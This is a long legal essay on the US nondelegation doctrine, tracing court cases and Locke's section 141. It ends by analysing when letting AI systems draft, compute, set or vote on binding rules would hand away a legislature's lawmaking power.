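In some states even an amendment may not be enough. In 1990 California's voters approved an initiative that, among other things, barred state courts from giving criminal defendants greater rights than the federal Constitution did. The state's Supreme Court struck down that part in *Raven v. Deukmejian* because it moved so much of the state courts' power to interpret rights to the US Supreme Court. Voters can amend California's constitution by initiative, but a change this basic counts as a "revision", which the legislature or a convention must propose first.

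### Ordinary approval and constitutional change

Voters who cannot authorize a new lawmaker in an ordinary vote can do so by amending the constitution. The difference is partly one of form, since in many states a simple majority is enough for an amendment, and the same people might vote the same way on the same day. But with an amendment, voters at least decide directly who should hold power. The procedure also existed before anyone knew who would benefit, which gives the minority some protection against a legislature that invents a new kind of vote when it suits the majority.

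But constitutional change doesn't always involve a popular vote. In Delaware, two successive legislatures can amend the state constitution by two-thirds votes without asking the voters. Article V of the federal Constitution doesn't require a popular vote either. Two-thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, or two-thirds of the state legislatures can require Congress to call a convention to propose one. Three-quarters of the states, now 38 of the 50, must then ratify it, through their legislatures or through special conventions, whichever Congress chooses.

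If 70 per cent of Americans voted in a national referendum to let someone other than Congress make federal laws, the result would have no legal force. A constitutional amendment could transfer that power, even if most Americans disliked the idea. Thirteen states could block a very popular amendment, and the thirteen smallest have less than 5 per cent of the population. Akhil Amar, a law professor at Yale, argued in 1988 that a national majority may also amend the Constitution outside Article V, because the people are sovereign. The founders had ignored the existing rules for amendment, which required every state legislature to agree. But Americans have never used Amar's route, which Booth would have called revolution.

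Article V meets Locke's objection to a legislature acting alone, since Congress can propose a new lawmaker but can't ratify the proposal. Ratification by state legislatures less clearly amounts to the people's consent, because voters today mostly elect state legislators for other reasons. The people arguably authorized this procedure when they adopted the Constitution, but that was in 1788. Special conventions would come closer to consent, because voters could choose delegates for their views on the proposed transfer. Congress has required conventions only once, for the amendment that ended national Prohibition in 1933.

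## How much lawmaking power may Congress hand over today?

Congress may hand over a great deal of lawmaking power if it says so clearly and gives the recipient some idea of what the power is for. The Supreme Court still holds that Congress cannot delegate legislative power, but it has struck down federal statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. It usually finds that Congress supplied an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy to follow and some limits on the power, and upholds the grant. In recent years the Court has also refused to read vague statutes as granting very large powers. These rulings have blocked policies of both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, but Congress remains free to grant the same powers in plainer words.

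### Tariffs and the intelligible principle

In 1890 Congress let sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides into the country free of duty. The President had to suspend this exemption for any country that exported these goods and charged duties on American products that he considered "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". Rates already set in the act would then apply. Importers argued that this made him a lawmaker. In *Field v. Clark* (1892) the Court agreed that Congress cannot delegate legislative power but upheld the act. It reasoned, as in the *Brig Aurora* case, that the President had only found that Congress's condition was met.

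Two justices accepted the result but thought this part of the act did delegate legislative power. They had a point, because whether a foreign duty is unreasonable is partly a matter of opinion. But Congress had left the President very little discretion. He could only suspend or restore an exemption for five kinds of goods, and Congress had set the duties that applied during a suspension.

Congress gave the President more power in 1922, when it let him change tariff rates. He could raise or lower a duty by up to half if needed to equalize the cost of making a product in the United States and in the main competing country. President Calvin Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, the most the law allowed. An importer sued, and in *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928) the Court unanimously upheld the law. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote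 that Congress does not delegate legislative power if it lays down "an intelligible principle" that the recipient must follow.

The principle in that case was fairly strict. If a chemical cost ten cents a pound to make in America and seven cents in Germany, the duty was supposed to be the difference, three cents. Officials might argue about the costs, but once they agreed on those, they had little left to decide. Later courts used Taft's phrase to uphold much looser instructions.

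### The two defeats of 1935

Both provisions that the Court struck down came from the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, which Congress passed to fight the Depression. One let President Franklin Roosevelt ban interstate shipments of "hot oil", which was oil pumped in excess of state quotas. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, eight justices held that Congress had given him no policy to follow in deciding whether to impose the ban. Justice Benjamin Cardozo dissented because he found enough guidance in the rest of the act.

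The power over hot oil was narrow. It covered one product, and Roosevelt could only ban the shipments or allow them. Its defect was that Congress hadn't told him when to do either.

The other provision was far broader. It let the President approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries but didn't define fair competition. Trade groups usually drafted the codes, and breaking one was a crime. The code for New York's poultry trade often barred butchers from letting customers pick their own chickens, which caused problems for kosher butchers such as the Schechter brothers. In *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, the Court unanimously overturned their convictions. Even Cardozo agreed this time, calling the act "delegation running riot".

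### Power in private hands

Another problem with the poultry code was that businesses had written rules for their own competitors. The Court considered the same problem in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Under a 1935 act, companies that mined two-thirds of the country's coal could agree on maximum working hours with the representatives of more than half of the miners, and everyone else in the industry had to obey. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form", reasoning that officials are presumably disinterested, while a mine owner's competitors may want to harm him. Lawyers don't usually count the act as a third law struck down under the nondelegation doctrine, because the Court based this part of its decision on the constitutional right to due process.

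The Court soon made clear that private groups could still propose a rule or withhold their consent to it, as long as they did not have the final say over what it required. Under a tobacco law, the Secretary of Agriculture could require inspections at an auction market only if two-thirds of the growers voting approved. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939) the Court upheld the law because Congress had written the rule and made only its use depend on a vote, much as Justice Agnew had reasoned about liquor licences in Pennsylvania. In 1940 the Court upheld a new coal law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

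### Prison sentences and clean air

After 1935 the Court accepted very general instructions from Congress. It let agencies regulate broadcasting in the "public interest" and set "fair and equitable" prices during the Second World War.

In 1984 Congress created the United States Sentencing Commission to stop federal judges from giving very different sentences for similar crimes. The commission had seven voting members, at least three of them judges, and it wrote guidelines that courts had to follow in most cases. Congress told it which purposes and factors to consider, and limited the gap between the highest and lowest sentence in each range. The commission still had to decide how severely to punish hundreds of crimes. The Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989).

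Justice Antonin Scalia, the only dissenter, objected to the commission's job rather than to a lack of guidance. He thought officials inevitably make some law when they carry out a statute or decide a case, but the commission did neither. It only made rules, so he called it "a sort of junior-varsity Congress". This comes close to Locke's complaint in section 141 about legislatures that make legislators. If Scalia was right, a body can be an unauthorized lawmaker even when its instructions are detailed.

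*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) concerned the Clean Air Act, which orders the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set pollution limits that are "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. In 1997 the EPA set an ozone limit of 0.08 parts per million. A lower court thought the EPA had no principled way to choose between that figure and, say, 0.07, but offered to let it save the law by adopting a stricter standard for its own discretion.

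The Supreme Court unanimously held that the act already contained an intelligible principle, because "requisite" means exactly as much protection as people's health needs. Scalia, who wrote the opinion, also rejected the lower court's remedy, arguing that an agency given too much power by Congress cannot fix the problem by promising to use only some of it. This fits Locke's view well, because an agency that writes its own limits is exercising the discretion that Congress was supposed to restrict. Scalia added that Congress must give more guidance when a power affects the whole economy than when it covers something minor.

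Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice David Souter, agreed with the result but thought the Court should admit that the EPA was exercising legislative power, because its rules bound private companies. He would have upheld the grant anyway. His description is more candid, but to adopt it the Court would have to abandon its claim that Congress can never delegate legislative power.

### Gundy and section 141

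The Supreme Court came close to ending this permissive approach in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). In 2006 Congress passed a law requiring people convicted of sex offences to register wherever they live, work or study. Those who knowingly fail to register and travel between states face up to ten years in prison. The law has detailed rules for new offenders, but for about half a million people convicted before it passed, it only lets the Attorney General "specify the applicability" of these requirements and make rules for their registration. In 2005 Herman Gundy pleaded guilty to sexually assaulting a minor. He moved to New York after his release, and a federal court convicted him of failing to register.

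The Court upheld the law by five votes to three, but only four justices agreed on the reasons. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for them, read the phrase in light of the whole act. Congress had announced a "comprehensive" national system and defined a sex offender as someone who "was convicted" of a sex offence. She concluded that the Attorney General had to register earlier offenders as soon as feasible, so he could decide how to phase them in but not whether to include them. She warned that if this grant was unconstitutional, "most of Government is unconstitutional".

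Justice Gorsuch, dissenting with Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas, didn't think Congress had said this. The Justice Department had told the Court in an earlier case that the Attorney General did not have to act at all, could register some people and not others, and could change his mind at any time. Gorsuch objected that the country's chief prosecutor was writing his own criminal code. Kagan had the better evidence about practice, because the basic rule for earlier offenders had stayed the same since 2007. But she made the constitutional question easy by finding a limit that the disputed provision doesn't state.

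Gorsuch quotes most of section 141 but stops just before the sentence in which Locke says that the people granted a power to make laws, not legislators. The omission is a little odd, because that sentence would have helped him. Most of his reasons differ from Locke's. He argues that the framers made laws hard to pass in order to protect liberty, encourage deliberation and give minorities some influence, and that Congress would destroy these protections if it let one official make the rules. Locke's argument would apply even to a legislature that passed laws quickly and carelessly. Gorsuch is closer to Locke when he says that judges enforce the separation of powers to respect the people's choice to give lawmaking to Congress alone.

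In place of the modern intelligible-principle test, Gorsuch would let Congress do three things:

1. It could make the policy decisions about private conduct and let others "fill up the details", as Marshall had put it in *Wayman v. Southard*.
2. It could write a rule and make its application depend on a fact that the executive finds.
3. It could give wide discretion to the President or the courts over matters that the Constitution already puts partly in their hands.

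Gorsuch's test looks stricter than the current one, but it is hard to tell by how much. He suggests that the Court was right to uphold a law that let the Secretary of Agriculture regulate the "use and occupancy" of public forests to protect them from destruction. If deciding who may graze sheep in a forest is a detail, many modern regulations might be too. So Kagan probably exaggerated when she warned that most of government would be unconstitutional, though a judge who disliked regulation could use Gorsuch's test to do a lot of damage.

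Justice Samuel Alito gave Kagan the fifth vote, but said he would reconsider the Court's approach if a majority wanted to. Justice Brett Kavanaugh took no part, but when the Court declined to hear a similar case later that year, he wrote that Gorsuch's analysis might deserve further consideration. He linked it to a 1980 opinion in which William Rehnquist also quoted section 141 and argued that Congress must make major policy decisions itself. There now seemed to be five votes for a stricter rule.

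### The telephone fund

Those votes were not there when the Supreme Court decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. The case concerned a fund that subsidizes telecommunications service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Federal law has required telecommunications companies to pay into it since 1996. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the payments every quarter, and most companies pass them on to customers. If the fund needs $2 billion for a quarter and the companies expect $6 billion in relevant revenue, each company must pay about a third of its own relevant revenue. Congress set no maximum rate. It told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" and listed the kinds of service that deserved support.

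The FCC relies on a private non-profit company to estimate both the fund's costs and the companies' revenues. According to SCOTUSblog, a federal appeals court suspected that Congress had given the FCC too much power and that the FCC had given the private company too much, and it held that the combination was unconstitutional either way. At the Supreme Court, the challengers pressed the two objections separately and asked the Court to abandon the intelligible-principle test, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

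Kagan, writing for six justices, rejected these arguments. She read "sufficient" as setting both a minimum and a maximum, since a payment larger than the programme needs is more than sufficient. The challengers argued that a power to raise money needs a numerical limit, but she replied that Congress could satisfy such a rule by setting a limit so high that it restrained nobody. Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, dissented because he thought Congress had handed over its power to tax.

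Kagan's argument about numbers is convincing, but "sufficient" is a weaker limit than it sounds. The sufficient amount depends on how generous the programme is, and the FCC has a lot of influence over that. It could call the cost of a basic school connection sufficient, or the cost of a very fast one.

The majority followed the 1940 coal case and concluded that the private company only gives advice, because it must apply the FCC's rules, the FCC can change its estimates, and anyone who disputes its decisions can appeal to the FCC. The appeals court had doubted this because the company's estimates take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The FCC's right to reject the estimates may not mean much if nobody examines them. Still, the company was estimating costs under the FCC's rules, whereas the coal producers in the 1936 case were choosing the hours their competitors had to keep.

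Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined the majority, doubted that there should be a separate rule against private delegation. Alito had taken nearly the opposite view in a 2015 case about the railway company Amtrak, saying he saw no constitutional justification for giving regulatory power to a private body. The Court has not settled how much supervision of private bodies is enough.

### The tariff case of 2026

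While nondelegation challenges were failing in court, challengers were winning with the major questions doctrine. This rule of interpretation requires an official who claims a power of great economic and political importance to show that Congress clearly granted it. The Court used it to reject a vaccine-or-test rule for 84 million workers that was based on a workplace safety statute. It also rejected President Biden's plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt, which relied on a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules.

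The Supreme Court considered an even larger power in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. A 1977 statute lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property after he declares an emergency over a foreign threat. In 2025 President Trump relied on these words to tax goods from almost every country. He changed the rates often, and at one point most Chinese goods faced a total tariff of 145 per cent. On 20 February 2026 the Court ruled six to three that the statute does not authorize tariffs.

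The six justices in the majority agreed that a power to regulate does not ordinarily include a power to tax. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. When Congress lets a President impose tariffs, it usually uses the word "duties" and sets limits, such as a maximum of 15 per cent for 150 days. Kagan added that the statute's verbs and objects combine to give the President 99 powers over foreign property, and that, apart from the one in dispute, none of them raises revenue.

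The six justices in the majority disagreed over whether they needed the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett relied on it, and Roberts argued that Congress would not have given up its power over taxes in such vague words. Kagan, Jackson and Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, dissented. He noted that President Richard Nixon had defended a 10 per cent tariff in 1971 under an earlier law with the same words. He also found it strange that a President could ban every import from China but could not charge a one-dollar duty on any of them.

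Kavanaugh's point about the ban is his strongest, but it isn't decisive. A President who can set any tariff can raise large sums without asking Congress, whereas a ban on imports raises no money. The government itself cited projections that the tariffs would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion.

Gorsuch and Barrett also disagreed about why the major questions doctrine exists. Barrett had earlier used the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. Most people would not think this allowed a two-day trip to an amusement park, and Barrett thinks judges should read statutes with the same common sense. Gorsuch replied that the trip would certainly be fun, but that it seems wrong because the babysitter is an agent, and an agent needs clear permission to do something extraordinary. He cited old cases in which courts read powers of attorney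 narrowly, including one holding that a mine's manager could not borrow money on the owners' credit, even in an emergency.

Gorsuch and Locke both argue from agency, but they identify different agents. For Gorsuch, the President is Congress's agent, so Congress can authorize almost anything if it does so clearly. Locke treats the legislature itself as the people's agent, so even a clear grant is invalid if the people never let the legislature appoint another lawmaker. Barrett raised a similar difficulty when she asked why judges should interfere if the Constitution lets Congress grant a power. Courts can use the major questions doctrine to find that Congress didn't grant a power, but not to find that it had no right to grant one.

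Gorsuch thinks the tariffs also had a serious nondelegation problem, but the Court did not rule on it. It therefore remains uncertain whether Congress could pass a law letting the President set any tariff at any rate for any length of time.

### What Thomas would let Congress give away

Thomas wrote separately to argue that Congress could pass such a law. He says Congress cannot delegate "core legislative power", which he defines as the power to make rules that set the conditions for taking away someone's life, liberty or property. It may delegate its other powers, including those to raise armies, grant copyrights and regulate foreign trade. He counts tariffs among these other powers because people at the founding regarded importing as a privilege rather than a right. He also cites early laws that gave Presidents wide control over trade, such as the 1794 embargo act.

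Thomas quotes the opening of section 141 to support the nondelegation doctrine, but he adds a word, which makes Locke appear to write about "the Legislative [Branch]". Locke's own term could cover even a king. Gorsuch does not cite Locke in his concurrence. He cites James Otis's 1764 pamphlet, which copied section 141, but only as evidence of what the colonists thought about taxes.

Locke gives Thomas's theory some support. In section 147, which Thomas cites, Locke says that standing laws cannot direct a country's dealings with foreigners very well, so these must be left to the judgment of whoever conducts them. But Locke also forbids taxes without the people's consent. An American company that imports toys pays the tariff out of its own money, so Locke would probably have seen the tariff as a tax on a subject as well as a matter of foreign affairs.

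Gorsuch's reply to Thomas is mostly about the Constitution. The Constitution gives "all legislative Powers" to Congress and then lists them without separating those that affect life, liberty or property from the rest. Madison and Hamilton called several of the powers on Thomas's list legislative. Members of Congress objected on nondelegation grounds in the debates over post roads in 1791 and the army in 1798, though neither bill fits Thomas's definition of core power. Gorsuch adds that Thomas's theory would also let Congress give away its powers to borrow money and declare war.

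Thomas can explain the early statutes more easily than Gorsuch can. But under his theory, the nondelegation doctrine would strictly limit Congress's ability to hand over the power to impose a small fine, and would not limit its ability to hand over the power to go to war. That is hard to defend if the doctrine's purpose is to make the people's representatives take the most important decisions.

### Is voting the only thing Congress can't delegate?

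Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two law professors, would go much further. In *Interring the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2002), they argue that Congress uses its legislative power when it passes a statute, and an official who acts within that statute is executing it, however much discretion he has. On their view, Congress can't let anyone else vote on bills or use its members' other formal powers. It could therefore let the Secretary of the Treasury write the tax code, but not cast a senator's vote.

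Their rule is easy to apply, and it spares judges from deciding how much discretion is too much. They point out that Congress can protect itself by repealing the grant, refusing to fund the agency or questioning its officials. The rule also explains why the early Congresses passed broad statutes without much worry.

The main objection is that the rule protects Congress's voting procedure but lets Congress give away the lawmaking power that the procedure exists to exercise. Larry Alexander and Saikrishna Prakash replied in 2003 that legislative power is the power to make rules for people, so whoever authorizes an official to make such rules has given him legislative power. If Congress passed a one-line statute letting the President regulate commerce however he likes, its members would still cast every vote in Congress but might have nothing left to decide about commerce.

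Posner and Vermeule could answer that no Congress would be foolish enough to hand over its power over all commerce at once. That may be true, but Congress came fairly close to doing so for whole industries in 1933. Their view is also the hardest to reconcile with Locke's section 141, because their view lets a legislature appoint another lawmaker as long as the vote is valid.

### Accountability and expertise

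People who want a strict rule usually appeal to accountability. Gorsuch argues in *Gundy* that legislators who delegate can claim credit for tackling a problem and then blame the executive for what it does, while the executive blames Congress for the law. Voters who dislike a rule may not know whom to punish. The sex-offender law is a good example, because making states register everyone at once would have been costly and unpopular, and Congress left the problem to the Attorney General.

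But voters can also punish a President, who may be easier to blame than 535 members of Congress. Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor, argued in *Prodelegation* (1985) that delegation can make government more responsive for this reason. Agencies usually have to publish proposed rules, take comments and defend their reasons in court, whereas Congress can put an important clause into a thousand-page bill the night before a vote. So a strict limit on delegation would make legislators answer for more decisions, but it would not necessarily make those decisions more visible to the public.

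The usual argument for a lax rule is that Congress lacks expertise. Kagan has written that members of Congress often don't know enough to regulate sensibly, and know that they don't. They also can't predict how an industry will change. If Congress had to vote on a limit for every pollutant, it would probably copy the EPA scientists' numbers or not act.

Expertise justifies less delegation than its defenders sometimes suggest. Scientists can estimate how many more people will have trouble breathing if the limit for ozone is 0.08 parts per million rather than 0.07, but they have no special knowledge of how many such cases a country should accept to keep factories open. Rehnquist made this argument in 1980 about a law on toxic chemicals at work, which told officials to protect workers "to the extent feasible". He thought Congress had used those words to avoid deciding how much to spend to save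 a life.

The best rule would probably let experts settle questions of fact and make Congress settle the large questions of value, but the two are hard to separate. An agency often learns what a trade-off involves only after years of work, and by then Congress may be too divided to respond. Judges are also badly placed to decide which questions of value are large enough that Congress must settle them. That is a fair reason for the Court to strike down few statutes, but it doesn't excuse Congress for writing vague ones. Congress could also let an agency draft the most important rules and then vote on them itself, as some members have proposed. That would keep most of the benefit of the agency's expertise, although members might approve rules they hadn't read.

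The weight of either argument also depends on who controls the agency. In a separate opinion in the telephone case, Kavanaugh was more worried about grants of power to agencies whose leaders the President cannot freely dismiss, because voters then have nobody to hold responsible. If the President can dismiss the leaders, voters know whom to blame, but the agency's experts may give the answer the President wants, in which case Congress has in effect given its power to one politician.

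## When does giving a task to an AI system amount to handing over lawmaking power?

A legislature hands over lawmaking power when it lets an AI system decide what a binding rule should achieve, or how much people should give up to achieve it. It keeps its power if it uses AI to draft bills that its members then vote on, or to apply a formula they have enacted. The hard cases are in between, where a legislature states a general goal and the system works out the rules.

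The table compares five arrangements under the federal intelligible-principle rule and both readings of Locke's section 141. The broader reading bars a legislature from setting up any other lawmaker. The narrower one, which Mortenson and Bagley defend, bars it only from permanently giving away its power.

| What the AI system does | Section 141, broader reading | Section 141, narrower reading | Federal rule |
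|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts rules that officials adopt | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Computes a formula fixed by statute | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sets binding standards under a stated goal | Depends how much the goal leaves open | Allowed if the legislature can take the power back | Probably allowed |
| Chooses the goals | Forbidden | Allowed if the legislature can take the power back | Forbidden without guidance from Congress, but vague guidance may be enough |
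| Casts the legislature's votes | Forbidden | Forbidden unless members can take their votes back | Forbidden |

### AI drafts and officials adopt

Legislators have never had to write their own laws. Lawyers who work for Congress draft many of its bills, and lobbyists supply clauses for others. In section 134, Locke requires the legislature to give a law its "Sanction", not to write it. By that standard, a parliament that debates and passes an AI-written bill has made the law itself. The American Constitution requires both houses to vote on a bill but doesn't specify who must draft it.

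Much the same is true of agencies. If the head of the EPA adopts a pollution limit, people may object that Congress gave the EPA too much power, whether an AI system or the EPA's own scientists drafted the limit.

The problem begins when officials sign drafts they haven't read. They have still legally adopted the rule, and voters still know whom to blame. But in practice the system may be deciding, particularly if an official has to justify every change to a draft but never has to justify accepting one. A draft that recommends one limit and leaves out the alternatives can also hide a choice, because the official may never learn that a slightly different assumption would have produced a different rule.

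### AI computes a formula

Suppose a statute requires an AI system to tighten the limit on a factory pollutant whenever the lives saved, at $13 million each, are worth more than the cost. The system evaluates two successive cuts. The first would save ten lives and cost $100 million, and the second would save ten more lives and cost another $200 million. Ten lives are worth $130 million under the statute, so the system orders the first cut and rejects the second.

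The legislature decided how to weigh lives against money, and the system only calculated the limit that followed, though no legislator voted on that limit and every factory has to obey it. Locke could accept this on either reading, just as he could probably have accepted a royal council that listed plague-infected ports under an act of Parliament. The federal courts could accept it too, since the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law in 1928 that worked in much the same way.

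Even with a formula, whoever makes the estimates has some influence over the result. If the system predicted that the $200 million cut would save 16 lives instead of ten, the benefit would be $208 million and the cut would pass. Factory owners could at least dispute that prediction with evidence about the pollutant.

A gap in the formula is more serious. Suppose the first ten people would otherwise die 20 years from now. Economists often discount future benefits, counting them for less than immediate ones. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, saving those ten people is worth about $107 million today, and the $100 million cut passes. At 3 per cent it is worth about $72 million, and the cut fails. If the legislature didn't set the rate, someone else's choice of rate determines whether the factories must clean up at all.

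### AI sets binding standards under a stated goal

Now suppose the statute requires limits that "adequately protect public health at reasonable cost" but gives no formula for them, and that the system's limits take effect as soon as it publishes them.

In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue that Congress could let an agency use AI to choose regulations without violating the nondelegation doctrine. They imagine the federal workplace safety agency running a simulation in which simulated employers learn the most profitable response to each possible regulation. A simulated regulator tries out regulations that programmers have written in advance and selects the one that scores best on a measure the agency has chosen. In their view, the agency could even put that regulation into force immediately.

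Coglianese and Lehr base their main argument on the objective function, a mathematical statement of what a system should maximize, which machine-learning systems need to work. Courts have let Congress give agencies instructions as vague as acting in the "public interest", so Coglianese and Lehr infer that a goal precise enough for a computer to use must also satisfy a judge.

The point about precision is right, but it also matters who wrote the goal. If Congress asks for clean air in the public interest, and an engineer at the EPA turns this into a function that values a life at $13 million, the engineer supplied the precision. Under the 2001 ozone case, an agency's own limits can't rescue a statute, so a court would have to ignore the code and ask whether the statute's words gave enough guidance. At present it would probably find that they did.

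Courts dislike giving private groups the power to make rules, but Coglianese and Lehr also think that giving it to a machine is no more objectionable, because a machine lacks the self-interest that made coal companies dangerous to their competitors, and because officials can reject its rules or switch it off. They also regard algorithms as measuring tools, like the thermometers that food regulators use to decide how cold to keep fish. They cite a case in which the FCC relied on a private company, Arbitron, to measure radio audiences. A court allowed this because the FCC still decided whether a combination of stations served the public interest.

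The comparison with a thermometer doesn't work for a system whose limits take effect immediately, because nobody decides whether to adopt them first. When a thermometer shows that the fish is at four degrees, somebody still has to decide how much food poisoning to tolerate, just as somebody at the FCC still had to make a decision after Arbitron measured the audiences. Coglianese and Lehr concede that officials may be unable to supervise a very fast system while it runs and may only be able to correct it afterwards.

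Two parts of their argument are also out of date. In 2017 they could assume that people would have to write the possible rules in advance, because algorithms couldn't. A language model can now write a whole regulation from a one-sentence instruction, so nobody has to supply a list of options or a numerical goal. They also expected courts to defer to an agency's reasonable view that its statute allowed the use of AI, though they warned that this might change. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so a judge would now decide independently whether a statute that tells "the Administrator" to set limits allows a machine to set them.

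Other scholars worry more about whether such systems are compatible with the law. Bell (2021) argues that AI finds correlations that make little intuitive sense and outsiders can't easily inspect. Under administrative law, however, agencies are supposed to judge people by announced criteria, connect their rules to a purpose, and submit to outside review. Bell thinks this conflict will limit agencies' most ambitious uses of AI, at least for now.

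Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some AI systems are no longer just tools but actors in society. They mean that these systems make consequential decisions with little human involvement, not that they are conscious or are legal persons. They add that the nondelegation doctrine presupposes human decision-makers. Their argument is a good reason to distrust the thermometer comparison, but a court could respond to it either by extending the doctrine to machines or by concluding that a doctrine about human decision-makers doesn't cover them.

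On the narrower reading of section 141, Locke does not object to this arrangement if the legislature can take the power back. On the broader reading, whether he objects depends on what the statute leaves undecided. A system that only had to identify which chemicals cause cancer would be filling in a list. But an instruction to "adequately protect public health at reasonable cost" leaves open the question that factories and their neighbours most disagree about, so a system that answers it by setting binding limits looks like a new lawmaker.

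Coglianese and Lehr describe a rule that would state only that an algorithm will run continuously and update the standard. A factory might then face a different limit every morning. They suspect this would conflict with legal requirements for reasons and transparency. It would also conflict with Locke's requirement of standing, published laws.

### AI chooses the goals

If the legislature instead leaves the value of a life in the statute's formula blank and lets the system fill it in, the system might pick $25 million. Ten lives would then be worth $250 million, so the $200 million cut would pass as well.

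The science, the costs and the formula are all the same as before. The value of a life alone determines what the factories have to do:

- Below $10 million, they don't have to make either cut.
- Between $10 million and $20 million, they have to make the $100 million cut.
- Above $20 million, they have to make both.

Whoever sets the value therefore makes the rule. Legislators who leave it blank have chosen a method of calculation but haven't decided whether saving the second group of ten people is worth $200 million.

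Economists often estimate the value of a life from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Their estimates are useful evidence of the risks people will accept for money, but they don't establish how much a country should make factories spend to protect their neighbours.

On the broader reading, Locke forbids the legislature from leaving this choice to the system, because the people appointed the legislature to make it. Mortenson and Bagley's reading looks least attractive here, since it would let a parliament leave every important value to a machine as long as the parliament could later reverse that decision.

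The answer is less definite under the federal rule. If Congress gave no guidance about the value of a life, the statute would have the same defect as the "hot oil" provision of 1933. If Congress asked for a "reasonable" value, the Supreme Court would probably uphold the statute, because it has accepted guidance at least as vague. American agencies already choose their own figures for the value of a life. The stricter test Justice Gorsuch proposed in *Gundy* would probably require Congress to choose the number, because that is a policy decision about private conduct.

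Legislators could easily avoid the problem by having the system report that the answer changes at $10 million and $20 million, and then voting on a figure themselves. They would keep nearly all the benefit of its analysis and could revisit the figure every year. Many politicians would hate to publicly put a price on a life, which is probably one reason they might prefer to let a machine do it.

### AI holds the legislature's own vote

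A legislature could also let an AI system vote on bills in its place. In the United States this would be plainly unconstitutional. Only members may vote in Congress, and the Constitution requires representatives to be at least 25, senators to be at least 30, and both to have been citizens for several years. Even Posner and Vermeule accept that Congress cannot delegate its power to vote on bills.

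The broader reading of section 141 forbids a parliament just as plainly from giving an AI system all its votes. The narrower reading also forbids this unless each member has a personal right to withdraw their vote. Without that right, the parliament would need the votes it gave away to pass a law recovering them, so it would have given up its power permanently.

Some forms of voting on another's behalf are harmless. From 2020 until the start of 2023, the House of Representatives let absent members vote by proxy because of the pandemic. The colleague who cast the vote had to follow the absent member's exact instructions, so the absent member still decided. The same would be true if software passed on the member's instructions.

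A member who always votes as an AI system recommends is a harder case. The voters chose him and can remove him, and he casts the vote himself. In 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced 83 AI assistants for his party's members of parliament, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*. If these assistants only give advice, section 141 doesn't forbid them, even if some members take the advice every time. Voters might still feel cheated, and they would have more reason to complain if the member hid the habit than if he campaigned on it.

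### What administrative law can teach

People who write rules about AI increasingly use AI to help. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in administrative law, because legislatures and courts have long had a similar problem with agencies. An agency usually knows more about its subject than its supervisors do, and its goals may differ from theirs.

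Caputo recommends delegating to AI only for specific and limited purposes, and suggests leaving some decisions mostly to humans, such as the level at which an AI system's risks count as critical. AI systems that make decisions should have to give reasons, follow a set procedure and respond to public comments. A judge who knows no chemistry can still check whether the EPA considered the evidence and explained its decision, and people could supervise an AI system in much the same way. Caputo adds that researchers may eventually be able to learn more about why an AI system made a decision than anyone can learn about why a human official made one.

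One of Caputo's examples is an AI company deciding when a new model needs a full safety evaluation. As in the drafting case, an AI system could do the research and propose a threshold, and an accountable person would then accept or reject it. The threshold isn't a law either, unless a government adopts it, but a regulator could use the same procedure.

These safeguards depend on the reasons being genuine. Courts already struggle to tell an agency's real reasons from a justification its lawyers thought of later, and a language model can write a persuasive justification for almost any rule in seconds. Administrative law also works partly because officials care about their jobs and reputations, and it isn't clear what would play that role for an AI system.

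Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and warns that administrative law doesn't fit many problems of governing AI and that the Supreme Court is still changing it. Administrative law also can't resolve Locke's objection, because good reasons for a rule don't show that the people chose whoever made it.

### How governments use AI, and who signs

In the best-known government uses of AI, people sign the results. Albania's Diella looks most like an exception. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's website for public services. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to the Albanian Government. Prime Minister Edi Rama then announced that Diella would be a minister responsible for public tenders. According to Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* (2025), he promised that tenders would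 be completely free of corruption, and the opposition appealed to the Constitutional Court.

Diella's legal position is much weaker than its title suggests. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and that the decree appointing the cabinet didn't list Diella. The decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". In October 2025 DW found no evidence that Diella made any real decisions. The government's description of Diella's mission doesn't mention any power to decide or sign anything.

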